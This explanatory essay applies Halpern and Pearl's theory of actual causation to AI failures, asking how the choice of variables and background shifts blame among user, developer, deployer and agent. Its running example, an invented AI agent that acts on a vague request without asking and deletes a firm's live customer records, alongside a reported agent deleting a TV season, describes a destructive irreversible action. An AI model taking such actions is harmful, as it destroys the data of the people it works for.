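# How the Choice of Causal Variables Decides Who Is Blamed for AI Failures

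## What does it mean to say that something caused an AI failure?

Actual causation is the relation between one particular event and another that it brought about, such as a spark and the fire it started, or a command and the deletion of a file. Philosophers and lawyers have long tried to define exactly when this relation holds, and computer scientists now do too. This matters in practice because people who have been harmed usually want to know what caused the harm before they decide who should be held responsible.

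Harms that involve AI systems tend to have many candidate causes. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses steps and carries them out on a computer for a user. If an agent destroys something valuable, people may suspect the user who typed the request, the developer that trained the model, the deployer (the firm that connected the agent to its own systems) or the agent itself. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes an agent that reportedly deleted the whole final cut of the next season of a Swedish reality competition.

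Which of the candidates count as causes depends on what happened. It also depends on which facts the person modelling the case takes as given, how finely they divide up the rest, and which alternatives they allow. Ordinary talk about causes hides this dependence on modelling, so we need a precise account of what a cause is to see it.

### Particular events, general laws and blame

General causation holds between kinds of events, while actual causation holds between single events. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) contrasts "smoking causes lung cancer" with the claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking gave him cancer last year. In AI, "Vague instructions make agents delete the wrong things" is a general claim that a developer could test over a thousand runs. "The vague instruction caused Tuesday's loss" is a claim about one event. The general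 claim could be true even if something else caused Tuesday's loss.

Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, adds that claims of actual causation depend on what actually happened, and that people mostly make them afterwards. For example, it may be hard to predict whether a girl will throw a stone at a window or whether she will hit it, but once the window has broken, it is easy to judge that her throw broke it.

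A person can cause a harm without being to blame for it, and can bear some blame for a harm they did not cause. Chockler and Halpern give an example of each in *Responsibility and Blame*. In the first, a doctor's treatment kills a patient. The doctor caused the death but may not be to blame if the doctor had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure, although a court might care more about what the doctor should have known. In the second, a firing squad of ten marksmen shoots at a prisoner. One has live bullets, nine have blanks, and nobody knows who has which. Only the marksman with live bullets causes the death, but Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame takes account of what each man could believe before he fired, so all ten bear the same degree of blame, one tenth.

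Moral responsibility requires more again. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, who count autonomous AI agents among the reasons for wanting exact definitions, build it from causation, intention and blameworthiness. Blameworthiness in their sense depends on how much the person expected the act to affect the outcome and on what the alternatives would have cost. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, people do not typically blame Bob for Tom's death, even though Tom would have lived had Bob acted. (In this literature "degree of responsibility" also has a narrower, technical sense, as a number that reflects how close the outcome came to depending on a given event.)

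In practice, people still tend to settle causation before they assign blame. Hitchcock lists relevance to moral responsibility and legal liability among the marks of actual causation. For example, we hold the girl responsible for the window and expect her parents to pay for a new one. An inquiry that doesn't count someone among the causes will seldom examine what that person knew, intended or could have done instead. The firing squad is an exception, but such cases are uncommon.

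### The deleted database as a causal model

In an invented case, a user asks an agent to delete an old database but does not name it. The agent's AI model, as the developer trained it, acts on unclear requests without asking what the user means. The agent picks the wrong database and issues a command that deletes the firm's live customer records. The deployer had given the agent access to production, the live systems the business runs on, but had not installed a confirmation gate, which requires a person to approve a deletion before it takes effect.

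A causal model represents a case like this with variables and equations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, this framework is now the most popular way to connect causation with counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had gone differently. Each variable stands for something that could have gone more than one way, and its range is the set of values it may take. Six variables with two values each are enough here.

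| Variable | Value 1 | Value 0 | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (request) | The request does not name the database | The request names it | 1 |
| M (AI model) | The AI model acts on unclear requests without asking | It asks first | 1 |
| A (agent's action) | The agent issues the deletion | It does not | 1 |
| P (production access) | The agent has access to production | It has none | 1 |
| G (gate) | A confirmation gate is in place | There is no gate | 0 |
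| L (loss) | The firm loses its data | The data survive | 1 |

G = 0 means that the safeguard is missing. Because 0 is a value like any other, a missing safeguard can be a cause in the same sense that a command can.

McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* sets out three requirements for a usable list of variables, which the field accepts, at least in outline. The values of one variable must exclude each other, they must together cover all the possibilities, and different variables must stand for distinct things. The third requirement rules out using both "the agent issues a deletion" and "the agent issues a deletion at three o'clock" as variables, because the agent cannot issue a deletion at three o'clock without issuing a deletion.

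The equations give the value of each variable in terms of others:

- A = R and M. The agent issues the deletion exactly when the request is unclear and the AI model acts on unclear requests.
- L = A and P and not G. The firm loses its data exactly when the agent issues the deletion, has access to production, and meets no gate.

These equations run in only one direction. Halpern and Hitchcock (2010), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, compare the equals sign to an assignment in a programming language, where the right-hand side sets the value of the left-hand side. If somebody destroyed the disks with a hammer, L would be 1, but it would not follow that the agent had issued a command.

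All six variables in the table are endogenous, which means that the causal model's equations determine their values and that they can count as causes. (The equations for R, M, P and G simply copy a value from the background.) The background consists of exogenous variables, whose values the modeller takes as given. Here they cover whatever led the user to write loosely, the developer to train the AI model as it did and the deployer to configure the system as it did. They also cover facts that the story assumes throughout, for instance that no backup survives. The actual values of all the exogenous variables together make up the context. Halpern and Pearl (2001), in *Causes and Explanations*, use the example of a forest fire, where a modeller would normally put the oxygen in the air and the dryness of the wood in the background. Nothing in the background can come out as a cause, so the choice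 of what to put there can change which causes the model identifies.

An intervention sets a variable to some value from outside and leaves every other equation as it was, so it can affect only that variable and those that depend on it. For example, if something stops the agent's command at the last moment, we replace the equation A = R and M with A = 0 and solve the causal model again. L becomes 0, which means the data survive. R and M stay at 1 because blocking the command doesn't change how the request was worded or how the developer trained the AI model.

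Halpern and Pearl define causation using a model that already contains causal information, which may look circular. They answer that the equations carry general knowledge about what leads to what, while the question concerns one particular event. The equation for L would be the same on a day when nobody asked for a deletion and nothing went wrong, so we cannot tell from it alone whether there was a loss, let alone what caused it.

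### The but-for test and its two gaps

In law, an event is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. To apply this test in a causal model, we intervene to set the event's variable to a different value, then solve the equations. If the user had named the database, then R = 0, so A = 0, and so L = 0. The vague request is therefore a but-for cause of the loss.

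The but-for test fails in some cases, and Hitchcock traces awareness of one of them, overdetermination, back to at least 1925. In overdetermination, two causes act together and each is sufficient for the effect. For example, lightning might strike a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, when either alone would have burned the forest down. Removing only one of them would not have prevented the fire, so neither is a but-for cause, and by this test the fire seems to have no cause.

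In preemption, one sufficient cause acts first, and another would have produced the same effect if it had not. In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, are holding stones. Billy lets Suzy throw first, and her stone breaks the window. If she had not thrown, he would have, and the window would still have broken. Her throw therefore fails the but-for test, although it is natural to judge that she broke the window.

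### Halpern's modified definition

Halpern's definition of 2015 closes both gaps by relaxing the but-for test in a controlled way. Take a causal model and a context. Let X = x be the candidate cause, which may be one event or several events together. It is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some other value that X could have taken, and some set W of other variables (possibly none), such that the outcome disappears when one changes X to that other value while holding every variable in W at the value it actually had.
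3. No smaller part of X = x satisfies the other two conditions on its own.

The middle condition is the substantive one. When W is empty, it is the but-for test. Otherwise, we hold the variables in W at their actual values and then apply the but-for test. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) expresses the idea without equations: A is a cause of B if A is a but-for cause of B, conditional on something else that is true.

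In the window story, Suzy throws a stone and Billy does not. If we hold Billy's inaction fixed and remove Suzy's throw, no stone flies and the window stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Billy's inaction is not a cause, because the window would still have broken if he had thrown too.

Freezing Billy is open to question, because in the story he would have thrown if Suzy had not. Halpern and Pass concede that the move looks ad hoc at first, but they argue that people already reason this way when they care about only one route from cause to effect. Suppose that an applicant's gender affects a loan decision both through salary and through the lender's impression of the applicant's reliability, and that only salary is a legitimate consideration. To isolate the influence through salary, one holds the impression at its actual value and varies the gender. Suzy's throw also affects the window by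 two routes, directly and by keeping Billy from throwing, and freezing Billy leaves only the direct one. Halpern gives a simpler reason, which is that people who argue about who broke something point to what actually happened, so the test should freeze variables only at their actual values.

The requirement that no smaller part will do excludes irrelevant events. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping a cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. The requirement also affects what counts as a cause in cases of overdetermination. In the forest example, changing the lightning alone does not prevent the fire, because the match would still start it, and holding the match at its actual value does not change that. Changing both does prevent the fire, so the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is only part of a cause. Halpern remarks that what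 people call a cause in everyday language often corresponds to a part of a cause in this sense.

The earlier definition by Halpern and Pearl also lets the other variables take values they did not actually have, though a further condition limits these changes. The lightning then counts as a cause by itself, because we can suppose that nobody dropped the match.

No one has proved that any of these definitions is the right one, and Halpern says he knows of no way to argue convincingly that one is. Hitchcock thinks that none of the definitions so far fits all of people's judgments. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) reports that new proposals and counterexamples are still appearing, and describes Halpern and Pearl's definitions as the most influential. The modified version is the simplest of these to state, and it is already used on AI failures. *AUDITA* (2026), a system for auditing groups of AI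 agents, grades their messages by it. The choice among the versions makes no difference for the deleted database, because Halpern proves that every but-for cause is a cause under the original definition, a revision that he and Pearl published in 2005, and the modified definition.

### Everyone is a cause

It remains to run the test on each variable in turn.

| Change | Does the agent issue the deletion? (A) | Does the firm lose its data? (L) |
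|---|---|---|
| None: what actually happened | Yes | Yes |
| The user names the database (R = 0) | No | No |
| The AI model asks when a request is unclear (M = 0) | No | No |
| Something stops the agent from issuing the deletion (A = 0) | No | No |
| The deployer withholds production access (P = 0) | Yes | No |
| The deployer installs a gate (G = 1) | Yes | No |

The vague request, the AI model's readiness to act, the deletion command, the production access and the missing gate are all but-for causes, because changing any one of them would have saved the data. All five are therefore actual causes on Halpern's definition, and we don't need to hold any other variable fixed to show this. Because each is a cause by itself, no combination of them counts as a further cause.

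The three parties could argue for a long time on this basis. The user can point out that a more careful agent would have asked. The developer can reply that no customer records would have been at risk if the deployer had kept the agent out of production or put a gate in its way. The deployer can reply that a gate would have had nothing to stop if the user had typed a name. All three claims are true, and the causal model supports them equally.

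The equations also contain no hidden asymmetry that would single out one party. Substituting the equation for A into the equation for L shows that the firm loses its data exactly when R and M and P and not G. Swapping any two of these four conditions leaves the equation true in the same cases. The deletion command comes between two of the conditions and the loss, so it was the last thing anybody did before the data vanished, but the definition gives no extra weight to the last action. Singling out one party requires a further judgment, such as a view about which of the five conditions was abnormal or a decision to treat some of them as background.

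People often single out different causes of the same event. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example of a serious traffic accident, a traffic engineer might blame the bad design of the road, an educator the poor training of drivers, a sociologist the pub near the highway where the driver got drunk, and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. Halpern and Hitchcock regard each answer as reasonable and argue that causal models can accommodate all of them, given a suitable choice of variables. The four experts could agree on every fact, and on what would have happened if the road had been straighter or the pub had been shut.

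That is possible because a causal model has two parts: variables, which the modeler chooses, and equations, which can be tested against the world. Once R, M and A are chosen as the variables, engineers can test the equation A = R and M by copying the firm's systems into a test environment, giving the agent the same request with the name of the database filled in, and seeing what it does. If it still deletes the customer records, the equation is false. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore treat the equations as objective, at least in principle.

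There is no such test for the list of variables. "Nature does not provide a uniquely correct set of variables", they write, and although they think a modeller can defend some choices better than others, they do not expect the reasons to rule out all but one. Halpern and Pearl had already accepted this consequence in the longer journal version of *Causes and Explanations*, where they observe that two closely related causal models can give different answers about whether one event caused another. They call this "a feature of our model, not a bug", because it moves the argument to the right question, namely which model better represents the things people care about.

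Once someone has chosen the variables, the facts determine the equations, but they don't determine which variables to choose. For a firm that had no gate, an investigator could leave G off the list and write L = A and P. This equation would still correctly describe what would have happened at that firm if the user, the developer or the agent had acted differently, but the investigator could not use it to name the missing gate as a cause.

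## What changes when a fact is treated as background?

An investigator can treat the gate's absence as background by leaving the gate off the list of variables, or by keeping G on the list as an exogenous variable with the value 0. The second option at least lets readers see what the investigator took for granted. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes the same choice for the oxygen in a forest fire. A modeller can include oxygen as an exogenous variable, or leave it out and write an equation in which a dropped match sets dry wood alight.

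Either way, a fact in the background cannot count as a cause. It also keeps its actual value while we test everything else, because Halpern's definition lets us change or hold fixed only endogenous variables. People tend to notice when a party is missing from the list of causes, but they more easily overlook that treating one party's conduct as background can also keep another party off that list, even though the second party's conduct is still in the model.

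### Taking a party out of the model

Suppose someone investigating the deleted database takes the production access and the missing gate as given, perhaps because every agent at the firm runs that way. With P = 1 and G = 0 fixed, the equation for the loss reduces to L = A. The user not naming the database, the AI model not asking, and the command itself are still causes, because the data would have survived if any one of them had been different. The deployer's two decisions mattered as much as before, but the causal model can no longer be used to show it.

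A different investigator might treat the AI model's readiness to act as background, reasoning that the firm knew what it was buying. The access and the missing gate would then count as causes again, and the explanation would no longer include the developer.

| Taken as given | Equations that remain | Causes of the loss | Who drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the six variables | A = R and M; L = A and P and not G | R, M, A, P, G | Nobody |
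| Access and missing gate | A = R and M; L = A | R, M, A | Deployer |
| AI model's readiness to act | A = R; L = A and P and not G | R, A, P, G | Developer |
| Vague request | A = M; L = A and P and not G | M, A, P, G | User |

The deletion command can also be treated as background. A security engineer might assume that any agent will eventually issue a bad command, and ask only why this one got through. The command then becomes exogenous, and nothing inside a causal model can influence an exogenous variable, so the request and the AI model, which together produced the command, must be removed too. The equation becomes L = P and not G, and the deployer is the only party left in the causal model.

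Even the full six-variable model, in which everyone included is a cause, leaves out people whose actions are treated as background. Halpern and Pearl describe a forest fire started by two arsonists, and they put the arsonists' motives and states of mind into an exogenous variable. If someone had paid the arsonists, that person could not be counted as a cause. In the six-variable model, the same is true of a manager whose deadline led the deployer to skip the gate.

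### Two agents delete at once

Now suppose the firm runs two agents from different suppliers, and both send a command to delete the customer records at the same moment. Either command alone would have deleted them. Let A1 and A2 stand for the two commands. Then L = A1 or A2, and A1 and A2 both have the value 1.

This is overdetermination, with the same structure as the lightning and the match. So if both variables are endogenous, the two commands together are the cause under the modified definition, and each is only part of a cause. In *Causes and Conditions*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965) discusses a barn that lightning strikes just as a tramp throws a burning cigarette into the straw. Mackie thinks we would ordinarily hesitate to say that either one caused the fire, and that our ordinary concept of a cause does not deal clearly with such cases.

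The supplier of the first agent now investigates and treats the second agent's command as background. With A2 fixed at 1, L equals 1 whatever the value of A1, so the data are still lost when the investigator sets A1 to 0. The model has no other action to change along with A1, so the first agent's command is no longer even part of a cause. The second agent's command cannot be a cause either, because it is in the background. The second supplier can clear its own agent in the same way, by treating the first agent's command as background.

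Neither supplier has made a mistake in the equation, and each is right that stopping its own agent alone would not have saved the data. But in each supplier's model, no agent's action caused the loss. Halpern gives an example with the same form, in which lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, but given the background conditions, the forest would have burned without either. Neither is a cause, and Halpern comments that the fire intuitively arises spontaneously. But if an investigator treats a second arsonist as background, the model of that fire looks just like the model of a spontaneous one.

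The deleted database did not show this effect because each cause of the original loss was a single event, so removing one left the others in place. On the modified definition, moving a variable into the background removes every cause that includes it and leaves the other causes unchanged, provided that nothing else in the model influences that variable. When two agents act at once, the only cause is the pair, so moving one agent's action into the background means that neither action is part of a cause any longer. This carries over to any score based on the verdict. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026), which uses the same division into exogenous and endogenous variables, assigns a degree of responsibility of 0 to a variable that belongs to no actual cause.

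### The causal field and mere conditions

The idea that a causal claim needs a background is much older than causal models. The road accident with four experts is Halpern and Hitchcock's variant of an example from Hanson's *Patterns of Discovery* (1958). One explanation for the experts' disagreement is that they treat different facts as background. The traffic engineer takes it as given that some drivers will be drunk or badly trained, and asks whether a better road would have saved this driver. The psychologist takes the road, the training and the pub as given, and asks why the driver got drunk that night.

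Mackie calls such a background the causal field, an idea he credits to the philosopher John Anderson. On Mackie's account, someone who asks for a cause is asking what separates the cases in the field where something happened from the cases where it did not. For example, "What caused this man's skin cancer?" may mean "Why did he develop it now and not earlier?" The field is then the man's own life, and a dose of radiation may be the answer. It may also mean "Why did he develop it when other men exposed to radiation did not?" The field is then the men exposed to radiation, and radiation cannot be the answer because they all received it.

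We can ask either kind of question about the lost database. If we ask why the firm lost its data on Tuesday and not on Monday, the answer has to be the vague request and the command that followed, because the AI model, the access and the missing gate were the same on both days. If we ask why this firm lost its data when other firms did not, even though their staff send equally vague requests to the same AI model, the answer will be the access or the missing gate. The user and the deployer can each choose the question that suits them and get a true answer.

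Mackie therefore treats "A caused P" as short for "A caused P in relation to the field F". He says that it is "in general an arbitrary matter" whether a particular feature belongs to the field or counts as a possible cause, but that it cannot be both at once. So an investigator who treats the missing gate as a standing feature of the firm's systems cannot also list it as a contributing cause in the same analysis.

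The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré thought the choice less arbitrary. As Lipton explains in *Causation Outside the Law*, they held that the law's distinction between causes and other necessary factors is often a matter of fact, not legal policy, and that it is based on the distinction people ordinarily draw between causes and "mere conditions". Halpern suggests one way to make this precise, which is to treat conditions as exogenous and potential causes as endogenous. If Hart and Honoré's view and Halpern's suggestion are both right, the choice of which facts to treat as background can be correct or incorrect.

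Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, draws on experimental psychology and finds good empirical support for Hart and Honoré's two main principles, abnormality and choice. But this evidence is about how people judge causes, and it helps most where their judgments are settled. Oxygen is a mere condition of nearly every fire, though Halpern and Pearl remark that it might be worth modelling explicitly for fires on Mount Everest. It is much less clear whether an AI agent's access to production systems is a mere condition of a failure or a cause of it. A firm will see the access as a condition if it gives it to every agent, and as a cause if it never does.

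### Voters who would never change their minds

In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2014) treats certain facts as background to answer awkward examples from the philosopher Jonathan Livengood. Jack and Jill live in an overwhelmingly Republican district, and neither votes. Jill would normally have voted Democrat but was disgusted by the process. Jack would normally have voted Republican but assumed, correctly, that his vote would make no difference. The Republican wins by a huge margin.

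On the older definition, which Halpern uses here, both abstentions come out as causes of the Republican victory. The test may suppose that enough Republicans had switched sides for one more Democratic vote to decide the race, and in a simple model Jack is as free to cast that vote as Jill is. Halpern's remedy is to make the two preferences exogenous, so that the model leaves open only whether each of them votes. A vote from Jack would then have been a Republican vote, so his staying at home is not a cause, while Jill's still is. (On the modified definition hers would be only part of a cause, since her vote could not have overturned a landslide without other people voting differently too.)

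The 2000 US presidential election raises a similar problem. People say that Ralph Nader, a third-party candidate, made Al Gore lose to George W. Bush. They do not say that Gore made Nader lose, although in a simple model Gore's voters are causes of Nader's defeat just as much as Nader's voters are causes of Gore's. Halpern assumes that enough Bush and Gore voters would never have changed their minds, and makes their votes exogenous. Nader then cannot win even if all the remaining voters switch to him, so the Gore voters who could have switched are no longer causes of Nader's defeat. Nader's voters are still causes of Gore's. The same mechanism cleared the two agents, but here it gives the answer that most people want.

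It also fits how analysts talk about a close vote in Congress, where they point to the swing voters rather than one side's loyal supporters. But Halpern calls the remedy "somewhat draconian". Loyalty comes in degrees, while a variable must be either exogenous or endogenous, so he asks at what point a preference should move from one group to the other. He thinks it more natural to leave the preferences in the model and rank the alternatives by how normal they are, though that method has its own difficulties.

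The same worry applies to the AI model's readiness to act. If the model acts without asking on every unclear request, a deployer could reasonably plan around that as a fixed property of the product. But if it does so on six in ten, it seems odd to take its behaviour on Tuesday as given. At some rate between these two, the developer would no longer count as a cause, and the theory does not specify that rate.

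### What the investigator cannot change

Halpern and Pearl describe an exogenous value as "given and out of the control of the modeler". Read narrowly, this only describes how the mathematics works. But it also suggests a defence of treating some facts as background, which is that the background is whatever the investigator cannot change. The road accident gives this defence some support, since a traffic engineer can straighten a road but can do nothing about a break-up.

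Applied to the deleted database, the rule gives a different background to each investigator. The developer can retrain the AI model but cannot reword its customers' requests or configure their systems, so it finds its own training among the causes and nobody else's conduct. The deployer finds the access and the missing gate. The user finds the vague request. A regulator might be able to make developers train their models to ask, and to make deployers restrict access and install gates, so it would find everyone except the user. (The deletion command can stay in the model as a cause in all four cases.)

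The rule has the advantage of stopping people from excusing themselves. In a dispute, a developer is likely to treat its AI model's behaviour as a documented fact, and a deployer is likely to say that agents are useless without access to production systems. Each treats its own decision as background, but the rule would let them treat only other people's decisions that way.

But it suits some purposes better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* distinguishes several uses of the notion of cause, including predicting events and supplying recipes for producing them, explaining what has already happened, and determining how far people are responsible for what follows from their actions. A party that wants to know what to do differently next time needs a recipe, so it has good reason to concentrate on what it controls. A judge deciding who was responsible,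 however, cannot change any of the five facts that led to the loss. If the judge applied the rule literally, all five would be background and the loss would have no cause.

The rule could be amended so that the background contains only what nobody could have changed. That seems more defensible, but it brings back all five causes, because somebody could have changed each of them. It also doesn't specify how far back to look for possible changes. A deployer whose software does not support confirmation gates could not have installed one on Tuesday, but it could have bought different software the year before.

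The original rule does worst with the two agents. Neither supplier controls the other's agent, so each may take the other's command as given and then find that its own agent was not even part of the cause. Both suppliers could follow the rule in good faith, and the firm would have no one to hold responsible for its missing records.

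## Can adding one more variable reverse the verdict?

An investigator who treats a fact as background removes it from the list of possible causes. Adding to the list can also change the verdict, even when nobody disputes what is already on it. The usual illustration is another version of the Suzy and Billy story, in which the children each throw a rock at a bottle. Both aim perfectly, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle. If she had not thrown, Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. People generally agree that Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's did not.

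Halpern and Hitchcock begin with three variables: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters), with the equation BS = ST or BT. This has the same form as the lightning and the match, so the modified definition again makes the two throws together the cause, while the earlier definitions make each throw a cause by itself. Neither answer singles out Suzy's throw, and no definition could do so using this equation, because swapping ST and BT leaves it unchanged. The equation would fit equally well if both rocks had struck at the same instant.

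To capture the fact that Suzy's rock got there first, Halpern and Hitchcock add SH (Suzy's rock hits the bottle) and BH (Billy's rock hits the bottle while it is still intact). The equations become:

- SH = ST
- BH = BT and not SH
- BS = SH or BH

Both children throw, so SH = 1 and BH = 0. To test Suzy's throw on the modified definition, we hold BH at its actual value of 0 and set ST to 0. Now neither rock hits and the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is a cause. If we remove Billy's throw instead, the bottle still breaks whatever else we hold fixed, because Suzy's rock still hits it. His throw isn't part of a larger cause either, since hers passes the test without it.

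### Two agents in a race

Now suppose that the two deletion commands from the last section reach the database a few milliseconds apart. The first agent's command deletes the customer records, and the second agent's command finds nothing left to delete. The equation L = A1 or A2 is still true, and it still treats the two agents alike. Let H1 mean that the first agent's command deletes the records and H2 that the second agent's command does. Then:

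- H1 = A1
- H2 = A2 and not H1
- L = H1 or H2

If we hold H2 at 0 and remove the first agent's command, the records survive. Removing the second agent's command never saves them. The first agent's command is therefore a cause and the second agent's is not, although both agents did the same thing and either command alone would have destroyed the records.

Halpern and Hitchcock conclude from the rock example that to argue that one event preempted another, one needs a variable whose value depends on which event caused the outcome. They point out that lawyers already present evidence this way. To show that A's shot killed the victim and B's did not, a lawyer might show that the bullet entered from the left, when B's would have entered from the right. The time of death can also be such a variable, if B's shot would have killed the victim a few seconds later.

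For AI agents, the evidence would usually be a log entry or a timestamp. A database might record that one command removed forty thousand rows and the next removed none. If the firm's systems record only that both agents sent a command, an investigator can still include H1 and H2 in the causal model, but will not know which had the value 1.

The verdict also depends on how the log records the deletion. A log might have a single field for the agent that performed it. Halpern and Hitchcock try the equivalent for the rocks, a variable that is 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does. They find that the shattering then never depends on Suzy's throw, because the variable has no value for the case where neither rock hits. Adding a value for "neither" would not be enough under the modified definition. If we remove the first agent's command, the records are still deleted, whether we let the field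 change to the second agent or hold it fixed at the first. The model needs a separate yes-or-no variable for each command.

### One equation, two stories

The race example clearly leaves out which command ran first. In other cases it is less clear that anything is missing. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn emailed Halpern one such case. Two power sources, A and B, can light a bulb C, and a switch S decides which one is connected. The bulb depends on A when S = 0 and on B when S = 1, so C = (A and not S) or (B and S). A, B and S are all 1, so the bulb is lit. Source A seems irrelevant because the switch has disconnected it. But under the 2005 version of the definition A is a cause, since the bulb would have depended on A if the switch had been the other way.

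Halpern replies with another story that has the same equation, so C takes the same value as before in every case. This time B is the switch. When B = 1, the bulb lights if either A or S is on, and when B = 0, it lights only if A is on and S is off. Yet in this story it seems reasonable to count A among the causes, since A and S are both on and either alone would light the bulb.

He separates the stories by adding what he calls structuring variables, which represent the ways the bulb can come on. For Spohn's story they are D (A powers the bulb through the switch) and E (B does). The equations are D = A and not S, E = B and S, and C = D or E. Since D is actually 0, A is no longer a cause, while B and S are. For the other story he adds one variable for each position of the new switch, and A remains a cause. The modified definition also separates the stories once these variables are in place.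 A is not part of any cause in Spohn's story, but in the other it is part of a cause together with S.

Structuring variables matter most when several rules can produce the same outcome. Halpern uses an example from Glymour and colleagues in which five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two voters agree, their choice wins. If the other four all vote against the first voter, the first voter's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so they go under the first rule. With only the votes as variables, Halpern finds that the modified definition makes the first voter's vote a cause but not the second's. Adding a variable for each rule makes both votes causes, as one would expect when the first rule decides the outcome. A firm that lets several AI agents vote on an action would face the same question if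 its voting rule had exceptions.

It is harder to say what a structuring variable stands for. Halpern concedes that nothing in Spohn's circuit corresponds to D or E, but thinks a modeller may still use them to describe how the bulb comes on. He insists, however, that D cannot simply be defined as "A is on and the switch is off", because a modeller must be able to intervene on any variable they add. Setting D to 0 when A is on and the switch points to A might represent a faulty connection.

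This condition matters a lot when two agents delete the records at the same moment. Halpern shows that adding variables to the model of the corresponding forest fire can make the lightning and the match separate causes, or leave the lightning as the only cause. Anyone modelling the two agents can make the same additions. Let B1 mean that the deletion happens through the first agent alone, B2 through the second agent alone, and C through both.

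| Variables added | Equations | Cause of the loss (modified definition) |
|---|---|---|
| None | L = A1 or A2 | The two commands together |
| B1, B2 and C | B1 = A1 and not A2; B2 = A2 and not A1; C = A1 and A2; L = B1 or B2 or C | Each command by itself |
| B2 only | B2 = A2 and not A1; L = A1 or B2 | The first agent's command |
| B1 only | B1 = A1 and not A2; L = A2 or B1 | The second agent's command |

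Halpern regards this sensitivity as a feature. A modeller who adds only B2 is interested in how the loss came about, but only in whether it was due to the first agent. The second supplier has the same interest, and could add B2 to clear its own agent completely. The first supplier could do the same with B1.

A log would not refute either of them, because B2 really is 0 whenever both agents act. A log can show that the race model is wrong for a simultaneous deletion, because H2 would then be 1, contradicting the equation H2 = A2 and not H1. A better reply is to ask the supplier what B2 refers to. To clear the second agent, the test has to hold B2 at 0 while removing the first agent's command and leaving the second's in place. If B2 is shorthand for "the second agent sent a command and the first did not", that combination is contradictory. So the supplier would have to point to something in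 the system that could fail separately, such as a piece of code that runs only when a single command arrives.

### Adding detail without changing the old facts

Some added variables change the story being modeled. In the five-variable model of the rocks, we could add a new way for Billy's throw to break the bottle even when his rock does not hit it. Billy's throw would then be part of a cause, but only because of that addition. Halpern calls this cheating and defines a conservative extension to exclude it.

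A causal model M′ is a conservative extension of M only if it has the same exogenous variables and keeps all of M's endogenous variables, perhaps adding more. It must also agree with M in every context: however we set all but one of M's endogenous variables, the remaining one takes the same value in both models. Halpern compares this to viewing the same scene through a better magnifying glass, which may reveal new things but should not alter what we knew about the old ones. He proves that if M′ meets these conditions, every statement about interventions that mentions only M's variables is true in both models or false in both.

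The five-variable model of the rocks is a conservative extension of the three-variable one, because the bottle still shatters exactly when somebody throws. The race model and all the additions in the table are also conservative extensions.

Halpern's result implies that but-for causes remain causes in every conservative extension. We can ask whether the data would have survived if the user had named the database. This question involves only old variables, so its answer is the same in every such extension. All five causes of the original loss therefore remain causes, however much detail of this kind anyone adds. A party can escape blame by adding variables only in cases of preemption or overdetermination.

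### Yes, no, yes, no

In 2010 Halpern and Hitchcock imagined an endless series of models, each with one more variable than the last. If the verdict eventually stopped changing, they argued, that would be a strong reason to accept the model at which it stopped. If it kept changing, a lawyer should be able to object to an opponent who relied on, say, the seventh model. They left open when each would happen.

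Halpern later proved that the verdict can keep changing forever, even if each model is a conservative extension of the one before. His theorem applies to any two events that both happened and have no influence on each other. It uses the 2005 definition, which lets us suppose changes in other variables only if restoring the candidate cause brings back the outcome, even when we undo some of those changes or return other variables to their actual values.

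Halpern's proof uses abstract variables, but we can illustrate its first steps with the two agents. We start with the second supplier's model from the last section. Its only variables are A2 and L, and in it the second agent's command is not a cause.

Adding A1 gives L = A1 or A2. If the first agent had sent nothing, the loss would have depended on the second agent's command, so that command is a cause.

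Next we add K, a log entry that copies A1, and suppose that a controller carries out the deletions. If the second agent has sent a command, the controller deletes the records only if A1 and K match. If the second agent has sent nothing, the controller deletes them when either A1 or K is 1. As long as the log is accurate, the data are lost in the same cases as before, so this is a conservative extension. But when we suppose that the first agent sent nothing, the condition in the 2005 definition lets us return K to its actual value of 1. A1 and K then differ, so the controller does not delete the records even when the second agent sends its command, and that command no longer counts as a cause.

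Finally, add N, a network link that is up and that the controller needs only when the second agent has sent nothing. If the link had been down, the loss would again have depended on the second agent's command, so the command is again a cause. If we then add a log entry that copies N and is checked in the same way, the command stops being a cause. This pattern can continue without end.

| Variable added | Is the second agent's command a cause? (2005 definition) | Modified definition |
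|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A1, the first agent's command | Yes | Part of a cause, with A1 |
| K, the log entry | No | Not even part of a cause |
| N, the network link | Yes | Part of a cause, with N |

Nobody would build a controller like this one, and Halpern does not expect such sequences in practice. He finds the theorem "somewhat disconcerting" but compares the ordinary case to a child who first thinks that throwing a rock is enough to shatter a bottle, and later realises that the rock has to hit it. Such discoveries should change what the child counts as a cause. But few further discoveries will matter, because most of what the child has left to learn would affect the bottle only in very unusual circumstances.

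### The price of stability

Halpern develops this idea into a second set of results by adding a normality ordering, which ranks possible courses of events by how typical or proper they are. A test for causation may then use only alternatives at least as normal as what actually happened. He also assumes that it is abnormal for any newly added variable to take a value other than the one its equation gives it in the actual context.

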